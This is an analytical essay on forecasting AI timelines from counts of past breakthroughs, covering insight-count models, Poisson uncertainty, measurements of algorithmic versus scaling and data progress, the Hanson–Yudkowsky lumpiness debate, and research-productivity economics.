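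The source of the examples can also bias the count. A commenter on the forum post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that its historical cases came largely from a project that looked for discontinuities, and that other important technologies had developed without one. A count of AI breakthroughs that began with famous sudden successes would have the same bias, because it would miss ideas that became important slowly.

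*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, an essay by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, extrapolates from past computer science breakthroughs and projects that computer history will converge around 2040. Extrapolating from a list can give an end date like this if the gaps between entries keep shrinking. For example, if each gap is half the one before, all the remaining gaps add up to the length of the most recent one. But the gaps will also shrink if the person making the list remembers more about recent times than remote ones. Schmidhuber's wider list of historical milestones includes the spread of Islamic science and the arrival of a mathematical theory of universal AI. He asks whether people will later consider the theory a milestone, and advises readers to take the list with a grain of salt.

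The count can also be biased too low, because the importance of a new idea may take years to become clear. A count made in 2017 might have missed the transformer, and a count made now may be missing something from the past two years. It is hard to say which bias is larger. A partial remedy is to exclude the last few years from both the count and the period used to calculate the rate, and to say so.

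### The Median Group's insights model

The Median Group, a small organization that researches global catastrophic risks, made the most systematic attempt at such a count in 2018. It listed major technical insights in the history of AI, along with who discovered each one, and built an interactive model from the list. The user guesses what percentage of the necessary discoveries people have already made, and the model calculates how long the rest would take. In a later version, the Median Group described an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that allows more capability with the same resources. This resembles the definition of a breakthrough used here, but leaves out the condition that compute and routine refinement could not have achieved the same result.

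*More Insight Timelines* describes the list as reaching back to China's Han dynasty, presumably because mathematicians of that period could solve systems of linear equations. The Median Group found that insights had arrived at a roughly constant rate since 1945, which is surprising because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period. Either each researcher was producing fewer insights, or the compilers had not yet recognized some of the later ones.

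The Median Group treated the number of insights AGI needs as uncertain and gave it a Pareto distribution, which allows for very large totals. In the simplest version of this approach, if people have found $n$ insights without reaching AGI, the chance that the total needed, $N$, exceeds some larger number $x$ is

$$P(N > x) = \left(\frac{n}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ means fewer breakthroughs probably remain. The user can set $\alpha$ by guessing the share of breakthroughs already found. If $s$ is that share when the total number needed equals its median, then $\alpha = \ln 2 / \ln(1/s)$.

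To see how much depends on $s$, ignore the insights from before 1945 and assume a constant rate over the 73 years to 2018. The remaining insights number $n(1-s)/s$ at the median and arrive at $n/73$ a year, so the median wait is

$$\frac{n(1-s)/s}{n/73} = \frac{73(1-s)}{s}.$$

The number of insights cancels out. Whether the list has fifty entries or five hundred, a user who thinks half the insights are in place gets a median wait of 73 years from 2018, one who says 80% gets 18 years, and one who says 90% gets 8. This removes the unit problem, because splitting every insight in two leaves the share unchanged. It also means that the list affects the median date only by establishing that the rate has been steady, and that the date depends almost entirely on the user's guess at the share of insights already in place.

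That guess is the remaining count in another form, and nobody can look it up. The Pareto distribution at least keeps the forecast from sounding too precise. With a guess of 80%, the middle 80% of outcomes in this simple version runs from 2.5 years to about 80. With a guess of 50%, which amounts to Lindy's law, it runs from 8 years to more than 650.

Oddly, the distribution implies a longer remaining wait as years pass without AGI. If breakthroughs keep arriving at the same rate for ten more years and AGI still hasn't arrived, the median share found is still 80%, but that 80% now represents 83 years of work instead of 73, so the median remaining wait grows from about 18 years to 21. A forecaster with a definite list of missing ideas would instead cross off the ones that had arrived and expect a shorter wait.

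*More Insight Timelines* suggests compiling further lists of this kind, for instance for AI alignment, with judgements about the relative importance of each insight. Weights would help with splitting, because two halves of an insight would each get half the weight and the total would stay the same. They would also show how uneven the record is. If the transformer mattered as much as the other six entries on the list of seven combined, and those six were equal, the seven would tell a forecaster about as much as 3.4 equally important ones. (The formula is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, here $12^2/42$.)

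### What three events can tell anyone

Suppose everyone accepts a list with three breakthroughs in fifteen years. The natural estimate is 0.2 a year, but a much higher or lower rate could also have produced three by chance. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.58 a year. At the bottom of that range, the chance of three or more breakthroughs in fifteen years is only 2.5%, and at the top, the chance of three or fewer is also 2.5%. Across the range, the average wait for three more breakthroughs varies from 5 to 73 years.

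Seven breakthroughs in ten years gives an interval of 0.28 to 1.44 a year. This overlaps with the interval for three in fifteen years, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because both counts could cover much of the same period. Newman's count of one breakthrough in 22 months is compatible with rates from one every 72 years to three a year.

Finer counting also makes this uncertainty appear smaller. If a forecaster splits the three breakthroughs into six, the interval becomes 0.15 to 0.87 a year, and its top is about six times its bottom instead of fourteen times. Splitting ideas therefore gives false precision about both the rate and the wait.

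A rate estimated from so few events should not go into the waiting-time formula as if it were known. One way to include the uncertainty is to start with every order of magnitude for the rate equally plausible and then update on $n$ breakthroughs in $T$ years. The chance of getting $k$ more within $t$ years works out as the chance of at least $k$ heads in $n + k - 1$ tosses of a biased coin:

$$P(T_k \le t) = \sum_{j=k}^{n+k-1}\binom{n+k-1}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n+k-1-j}, \qquad p = \frac{t}{T+t}.$$

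If three breakthroughs arrived in the past fifteen years and three more are needed, the chance that all three arrive within the forecast period equals the chance of getting at least three heads in five tosses of a biased coin. The coin's chance of heads is 25% for a five-year forecast and 40% for a ten-year one.

| Wait for three more | Rate known to be 0.2 | Rate estimated from three in 15 years |
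|---|---|---|
| Median | 13.4 years | 15 years |
| Within 5 years | 8% | 10% |
| Within 10 years | 32% | 32% |
| Beyond 20 years | 24% | 37% |
| Beyond 40 years | 1% | 13% |

Uncertainty about the rate again mainly makes late dates more likely. The range covering the middle 80% of outcomes widens from 5.5–26.6 years to about 5–46 years. Applying the same formula to the list of seven gives a 62% chance of three more breakthroughs within five years. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between 62% and 10%, so the choice of list matters more here than the statistics.

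The choice of dates can also bias the rate. Alexander's list has four landmarks from 2010 to 2024. Dividing four by fourteen years gives 0.29 a year, but this is too high because the period begins and ends with a landmark. There are only three gaps between the four landmarks, so 0.21 is fairer. Including the two years since 2024 lowers the rate to 0.19, if nothing in them qualifies as a landmark. The simplest way to avoid this bias is to choose a period for reasons unrelated to the landmarks, before looking at what happened in it. The last fifteen full calendar years would be one such period.

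### Whether breakthroughs arrive at random

All these intervals assume that breakthroughs follow a Poisson process, and AI's own record is too short to test that properly. A common test compares the variance of the yearly counts with their average, which should be about equal if events arrive at random. If we date the scaling hypothesis to 2018 and mixture-of-experts models to 2023, the variance for the list of seven is about two thirds of the average, which is consistent with random arrival. But with ten years of data, the variance would have to be more than about twice the average to reject random arrival, so the test could easily miss moderate clustering.

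Economists have longer records because they have argued for decades about whether major innovations come in bursts. The idea goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, who linked the bursts to long waves of economic growth. In *Breaking the Waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) combined earlier lists of basic innovations into a new series and used Poisson regression to test several definitions of clustering. They found support only for the weakest one, overdispersion, meaning that the counts vary more than a Poisson process allows. They concluded that economists who attributed long waves to clusters of innovations had claimed more than the evidence supported.

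The Poisson process is a fair starting point for forecasting breakthroughs, and there is no strong reason to expect them on a regular schedule. But its ranges are probably too narrow. If the variance is twice the average, seven past events provide about as much information about the rate as three or four independent ones would. The economists' lists also depend on hindsight, and a rate that drifts over the centuries can produce overdispersion even if breakthroughs don't come in bursts.

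Multiple discovery, where several people independently find the same thing, gives a different view of the role of chance. The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) reported in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* that he and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Derek de Solla Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, compared such figures with a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. Chance alone would leave 368 apples untouched and put two hands on 184, three on 61 and four on 15. The last three figures are close to Merton's.

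The apple model fits less well for discoveries with many discoverers. It predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers, but Merton had eleven. Some ideas are evidently much easier to reach than others, at least once the field is ready for them. The model also uses an arbitrary orchard size and assumes that the pickers are blindfolded, whereas researchers read the same papers and often drop a project when someone else publishes first.

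Still, frequent duplication suggests that much of the wait for an idea is a wait for its prerequisites. Highway networks and residual networks, two closely related uses of skip connections, both appeared in 2015, although the residual networks group knew of the earlier work. If two teams reach nearly the same idea within months of each other, losing one of them would probably not have delayed it by long. The timing then depends largely on earlier ideas and cheap enough compute, and several breakthroughs can become reachable at about the same time.

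Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each connection in a neural network, is harder to date. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in the 1970s, and several groups rediscovered it in the mid-1980s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Researchers could have found it at least sixteen years before most of the field adopted it. Deep learning then took more than two decades, and far more data and compute, to become the dominant approach.

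## How much past progress came from large ideas, small improvements and scaling

Counting breakthroughs can predict a date only if breakthroughs account for a good part of AI's progress. If most of it came from scaling, or from hundreds of small improvements, a forecaster could count the large ideas correctly and still be wrong about the date by decades. Researchers have tried to measure each advance's contribution by estimating how much compute it saved, but their answers differ widely. One estimate of the transformer's share of the improvement in language-model training methods is about a fifth, and another is nearly three quarters.

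### Measuring an idea by the compute it saves

Algorithmic progress can be measured by the compute it saves. A new method that reaches the same performance with a fifth of the compute has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5×. Because these gains multiply, researchers usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain is 100×, an idea worth 10× gets half the credit, since two 10× gains multiply to 100×.

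The simplest approach is to fix a level of performance and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the network whose success in a 2012 image-labelling contest set off the deep learning boom. They retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet.

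| Network | Total gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet, first version | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 44× | 1.8× |

The 44× gain means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have given 11× over the same period.

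No single step dominates this record. The largest, GoogLeNet, accounts for 39% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and it combined several ideas. Hernandez and Brown credited the whole gain to skip connections, sparsity (leaving out many of the connections), batch normalization (keeping signals inside the network in a steady range), automated search for designs, and a better choice of network size. They had only indirect evidence for most of this. The total also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. If training had stopped once the network was within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

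A worse flaw for anyone counting breakthroughs is that the method starts measuring only when some network first reaches the target. It therefore leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, and nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown gave another example from the board game Go, where scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned Atari games, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more compute, or worse. They thought that new capabilities probably accounted for more progress than the efficiency gains that followed. Ideas that create a new capability best fit the definition of a breakthrough, so records like this one undercount breakthroughs.

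### One curve through 231 language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a statistical approach. They collected results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. Each model had a score for predicting text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They related a model's error $L$ to its number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable connection strengths), the amount of training text $D$ and the publication date $Y$:

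$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}.$$

The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is from having too little text. Better methods shrink both terms over the years, as if the model and the data had grown. The effective model size doubles every $(\alpha/a)\ln 2$ years and the effective amount of data every $(\beta/b)\ln 2$ years. Since training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

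Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000×. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold in those years, so scaling accounts for nearly 60% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. They also compared pairs of models, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, scaling accounted for between 60% and 95% of the gain, with the higher shares mostly in later years.

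The study modelled the transformer as lowering the error by a fixed proportion, and estimated that achieving the same effect without it would have taken 7.2× as much compute. That equals about two years of average algorithmic progress. On a logarithmic scale, it is a fifth of the 22,000×. The 95% interval runs from 3.3× to 45.7×, so the share could be between 12% and 38%.

The other four fifths didn't necessarily come from small improvements. The equation is built on steady exponential progress, so it would produce a smooth line through the record even if three large ideas had caused all the progress. Ho and colleagues warned that their model can't reliably estimate the value of individual innovations. They tested whether the pace changed after various dates and found no clear slowdown after the transformer, but they had too little data to detect a subtle change.

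The 22,000× estimate is shaky, and nobody has directly observed a gain of that size. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that the equation treats every laboratory as equally skilled at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the estimate could be far off in either direction. Anson Ho, the first author, accepted the point in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and wrote that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

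### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000× by experiment. Starting from a small transformer, they changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. They tested five kinds of component:

- the activation function, which determines each unit's output from its input
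- the positional encoding, which tells the network the order of the words
- normalization
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training
- the optimizer, the procedure that works out those adjustments.

None of these gave as much as a 2× gain. Normalization and the optimizer mattered most, while the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before 2017, which reads text one piece at a time. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9× gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so some of them evidently overlap. Anyone who combines published claims for individual techniques will probably overestimate their total effect.

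Published estimates for the improvements the experiments didn't test are 2× for mixture of experts, about 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Including these brings the total to about 76×, which is still 290 times too small.

The team then trained each design at a range of sizes. A modern transformer and a "retro" one, with four of its components put back to early versions, improved at almost the same rate as compute increased. The LSTM fell further and further behind. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2017, the gap was about 77×. (Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 60× that they attribute to the 2024 statistical study. That study's own estimate was 7.2×. The larger figure resembles one from Hernandez and Brown, who found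 that a transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.)

Extending the curves to the budgets of 2023 gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

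The second row is Chinchilla scaling, named after the model that demonstrated it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models, but in 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. This change was the second most valuable in the breakdown, yet it is neither among Alexander's six landmarks nor on the reader's list of seven breakthroughs. Mixture of experts is on the reader's list, and its value in the breakdown is 2×.

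There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. The LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure compute, and the table extrapolates the results by about five orders of magnitude. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML conference has a total of 6,930×, about twice the figure in the current paper. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The paper's main conclusion is more reliable than its total. The share that depends on scale was close to 90% in the abstract and is 88% now, and the two large changes still account for most of the improvement when the difference between the curves is 25% larger or smaller.

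### Why the same idea can look minor or decisive

Once the part of the error that no method can remove is subtracted, suppose the old method's error falls with compute $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new one's as $bC^{-\beta}$. Setting the two errors equal gives the gain over an old-method run that uses compute $C$:

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the compute term disappears and the gain is the same at every scale, as it was for most small changes to the transformer. If $\beta$ is larger, the gain grows with compute.

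Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical new method worth 2× at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 1,000× at $10^{25}$. If the gain follows a power law in compute, the exponent is about 0.27, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. A bundle of tweaks worth 10× at every scale would be more valuable than this method up to about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, but at $10^{25}$ the method would be worth a hundred times as much as the tweaks. Two careful researchers with different compute budgets could therefore rank the same ideas in opposite orders. The method's value at large scale is also hard to predict from small tests, because an exponent a quarter higher or lower would change the 1,000× to about 4,700× or 210×.

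This makes it harder to tell what progress in a given year consists of. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1× a year. At that pace, the method in the example would show up as 46% algorithmic progress every year, even if no one invented anything new. In their own data, transformers with mixture of experts improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. A smooth upward curve is therefore equally compatible with a steady stream of small improvements and with one large idea combined with growing compute.

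The literature may already contain another idea whose value grows with compute but that looks unremarkable because nobody has tried it at scale. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

### The case for better data

The statistical study could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text, and some researchers think better text explains most of the gain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that the past three years or so had brought few truly algorithmic improvements with a massive effect. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", an extra training stage on selected data, and both depended heavily on their datasets.

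Anson Ho found this partly convincing. GPT-2, from 2019, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. If software improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the second would be about a million times more efficient, and the differences in design hardly seem enough to explain that. Data might explain more of it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities for 3% of the compute. (That figure flatters the small model, because it leaves out the cost of training BERT.)

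In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han measured how much better data and better recipes each contributed to progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better recipes a 3.7× gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

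The combined gain was again smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44×, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years.

Their result doesn't really contradict the LSTM experiments. Every recipe they tested was already a transformer, so the comparison left out the largest item in the earlier breakdown, and a modest 3.7× for everything since fits the finding that later design changes were small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an informal review that draws on the same experiments, similarly concludes that the transformer made a huge difference and that other changes to the core learning method have added perhaps another 10× since 2018. The two teams also measured different things, and a cleaner set of web pages can improve a model's answers to questions without much improving its predictions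 of a fixed sample of text.

Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to store mediocre text along with the good. They also left out synthetic data (text that other models generate). Most of the collections they compared were selected from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much people can improve a fixed archive.

If the data explanation is right, counting breakthroughs would miss this source of progress. Filtering web pages, removing duplicates and choosing a mixture of sources are small improvements, and no list of landmarks includes them.

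### Jumps and steady progress in other fields

Computer science has a longer record than deep learning. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family consists of the known ways to solve one problem exactly. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone had found a way to avoid a calculation that grew exponentially. Algorithms had "large, but infrequent improvements", while hardware improved smoothly.

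The value of an improvement depended on scale here too. If one method takes $n^2$ steps to handle $n$ items and a better one takes $n\log_2 n$, the better method is 100 times faster with a thousand items and 50,000 times faster with a million. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems of a thousand items and by 28% a year for problems of a billion items.

This looks like strong support for large ideas partly because of how Sherry and Thompson defined an improvement. They counted a new algorithm only if it changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so they would have left out a tweak that made a program 30% faster at every size. Exact methods for sorting or searching may also be a poor guide to neural networks, which find only approximate answers.

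Progress looks smoother when it is averaged over many problems. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 practical optimization problems on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, with the hardware held fixed. They attribute part of the smoothness to the mixture of problems, since a jump on one hardly changes the total. General AI performance is also an average over many tasks, so large ideas behind it could be hard to see.

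*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research project AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from across technology, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. It counted a jump as large if it delivered at least a century of progress at the previous rate at once. Ten events produced large jumps that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for instance, delivered about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. On average, large, clear jumps made up 14% of the total progress in a trend. That figure is closer to an upper bound than an estimate, because the researchers deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

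Two of the trends came from AI, and neither jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. One was the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012, though AlexNet could be compared with only two earlier years of results.

AlexNet belongs on any list of turning points in AI but didn't cause a jump, so a breakthrough evidently doesn't have to. Several inventions in the survey instead changed the speed of later progress. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. One new superconducting material sped up the rise in the record temperature for superconductivity from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The transformer's steeper curve resembles these cases. A forecaster who waits for a jump may therefore not notice a missing breakthrough until years after it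 arrives.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpiness

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since about 2008 over whether AI progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes from a few large advances. Their disagreement began over whether one project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thinks this is very unlikely, because in most fields the bulk of the value comes from many small innovations.

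In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that a graph of the best locomotive at each date isn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest steps are a small part of the total rise. He added that a fundamental insight usually needs many smaller ones before it works, which spreads out its effect.

Yudkowsky expects a few insights to matter greatly. One of his arguments is that the human genome can hold only about 750 megabytes of information, so the basic design of the brain can't be very complicated. He later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used nothing that people had learned about the game, yet it played better than the versions that had used human games.

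Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that one big advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large such events usually are. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky had asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending, and Hanson suggested checking whether machine learning citations are unusually concentrated in a few papers, as they should be if progress in the field is unusually lumpy. Citations follow nearly the same distribution in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year, and Hanson expected machine learning to be no different.

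The citation test is weaker than it looks, because papers attract citations partly by already having many, according to research that Hanson quotes. This could produce the same distribution of citations in every field, however much the underlying advances differed in size. Hanson considered a related possibility, that citations reflect only an advance's rank within its field, but thought it would be a surprising coincidence. Some readers doubted that published papers were the right place to look. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that the people who call machine learning lumpy point to published results themselves.

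Another reader gave the atomic bomb as an example. Many of the advances behind it did nothing to increase the largest explosion anyone could make, but together they took the bomb's yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson could accept most of this, since he too thinks large results need many small contributions. But the example shows that small steps in research can produce a large step in what a technology can do.

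The development of language models has partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In the early debate, Hanson dismissed as fantasy the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Developers now build the most capable systems in a way close to that, so Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on this point. Hanson has been more accurate about the pace and spread of progress. The transformer may be the kind of single large advance he asked to see, but its value grew over years as budgets rose, and competitors could use it too because Google published it.

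Their dispute also affects how wide a forecast should be. Hanson said in the interview that if progress isn't lumpy, AI will take about as long as expected, give or take 10%. If steps arrive as a Poisson process, the spread is about 10% when 100 steps remain and 58% when three remain. But Hanson also put human-level AI at least a century away, which looks far too long now. Small steps make the wait more predictable only if the forecaster knows roughly how many are left and how fast they come.

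### "The Bitter Lesson" and the ideas inside scaling

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for compute in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while but then holds progress back, and that general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake these systems. He singled out two such methods, search and learning, and drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

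Progress from scaling also depends on ideas, because somebody had to invent the methods that can use more computation, although people sometimes take the essay to mean that ideas hardly matter compared with hardware. LSTMs, like transformers, learn from data and have no built-in rules of grammar, yet extra compute appears to help them much less. Patel and Han make a similar point about later changes to the transformer. They think these changes were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, by stopping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, rather than because they saved compute. Such gains barely show up in experiments on small models.

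Sutton could agree with all of this, because his essay is about which ideas last, not whether they matter. It suggests that a forecaster's list of breakthroughs should include ideas that increase what extra compute can achieve and leave out clever but specialized techniques.

Compute may also help produce the ideas. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which need too much compute to explore until hardware improves. Learning from human feedback and reasoning training fit this description. Ho thinks that both would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow the arrival of breakthroughs. Forecasters who assume a constant number of breakthroughs per year are therefore also assuming, usually without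 saying so, that compute will keep growing about as fast as it did over the period they counted.

According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), the OpenAI co-founder called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected research to lead again from 2026. However, several entries on each of the two landmark lists discussed earlier date from the age of scaling.

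### What a breakthrough is worth in years

If advances differ this much in size, a plain count of them means little. One remedy is to use the earlier formula to convert them into an equivalent number of equal advances. The three rows of the LSTM breakdown then count as 1.8 advances in eleven years, or 0.16 a year. The five steps in image recognition count as 3.8 in seven years, or 0.54 a year. Both rates fall within the range of 0.1 to 0.7 a year that people have estimated from memory, so measurement hasn't narrowed that range much. The two records also omit most of what happens after a model's initial training, including reasoning and learning from human feedback.

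Another remedy is to convert each gain into time. If compute grows 4.1× a year, developers who lack an idea equivalent to a $g$-fold increase in compute can make up for it by waiting $\ln g/\ln 4.1$ years for larger compute budgets.

| Idea | Gain | Compute growth that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A typical change to the transformer | Under 2× | Under 6 months |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7× | 11 months |
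| The transformer, by the statistical estimate | 7.2× | 17 months |
| Early reasoning models, by a rough estimate | 10× | 20 months |
| The transformer at 2017 budgets, by experiment | 77× | 3 years or more |

The last row says "or more" because the gap widens as budgets grow.

This gives a practical test for the list of missing ideas. Suppose a forecaster expects to wait five years for an idea that would only make training ten times cheaper. Larger budgets would have the same effect in 20 months, so the idea doesn't belong on the list. An idea belongs there if no realistic budget could replace it, as may have been true of AlexNet in 2012. Efficiency measurements are least informative about these ideas, so the forecaster has to judge them some other way.

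The result of the test depends on how fast compute grows. If growth slowed to 1.5× a year, extra compute would take almost six years to replace the same tenfold idea. That is longer than the expected wait for the idea itself, so the idea would then count as a breakthrough.

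## Correcting the rate for growing effort and harder problems

A rate of one breakthrough every five years comes from a period when more and more people were looking for breakthroughs. Carrying that rate forward assumes that growing effort will keep offsetting harder problems. More researchers should find the next idea sooner, but the easiest ideas have probably already been found. Depending on which effect is stronger, an expected wait of fifteen years can shrink to seven or grow to nearly two hundred.

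### How fast the effort has grown

Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, grew 27% a year, from about 3,200 papers in 2017 to about 21,600 in 2025. This is only a rough guide to the number of researchers, because some people now submit more papers and many at AI companies no longer publish. Spending at the leading laboratories has grown much faster. OpenAI spent about $30 million in total in 2017, and reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development alone in the first half of 2025. At an annual rate, that is over 400 times as much, though much of it paid for compute.

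Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that when a field is new, narrow measures of effort often grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. Someone who used OpenAI's growth as the growth of the whole field would conclude that each researcher had become much less productive. The examples below assume that effort grows 30% a year, close to the conference figure.

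### The idea production function

Research productivity is the progress made per unit of research effort. If doubling a program's speed every two years used to take 100 researchers and now takes 1,000, research productivity has fallen by 90%, even though the program is improving at the same rate.

Economists describe the relationship with an idea production function. The usual version comes from Charles Jones (1995):

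$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the level already reached, such as the efficiency of some software, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. $I$ is research effort, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If it is 1, doubling their number doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling their number raises the rate by only 41%, because people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

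The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder progress gets as the level $A$ rises. If $\beta$ is 0, a given effort produces the same growth rate at every level. If it is 1, each doubling of $A$ halves that growth rate. A negative $\beta$ would mean that past discoveries speed up later ones.

The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is called the returns to research effort. When effort and the level of technology both grow exponentially, technology grows $r$ times as fast as effort. If $r$ is 0.5 and effort grows 10% a year, technology improves by 5% a year. If effort then stops growing and $\beta$ is positive, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

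The equation also implies that if each breakthrough multiplies $A$ by $m$, and $\lambda$ is 1, each one takes $m^{\beta}$ times as much total effort as the one before. For breakthroughs that each bring a tenfold gain, that is 1.6 times as much if $\beta$ is 0.2, and ten times as much if $\beta$ is 1.

### Chips, crops and medicines

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity across much of the American economy. It divides each field's research spending by the wage of highly educated workers to estimate the "effective number of researchers", meaning the number of people the money could have hired. It then compares this number with the field's rate of progress.

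Doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this literature from What's New Under the Sun, reports the results for crops. Research on corn and soybeans grew more than twentyfold counting only work on breeding and engineering better plants, or about sixfold counting work on pesticides and fertilizers too, but yields rose no faster. Cotton and wheat were partial exceptions, since steady research effort brought steady growth in their yields for long periods.

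For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from a disease with the number of publications or clinical trials about it. The years saved per publication or trial sometimes rose, mostly before 1990, but fell over the long run.

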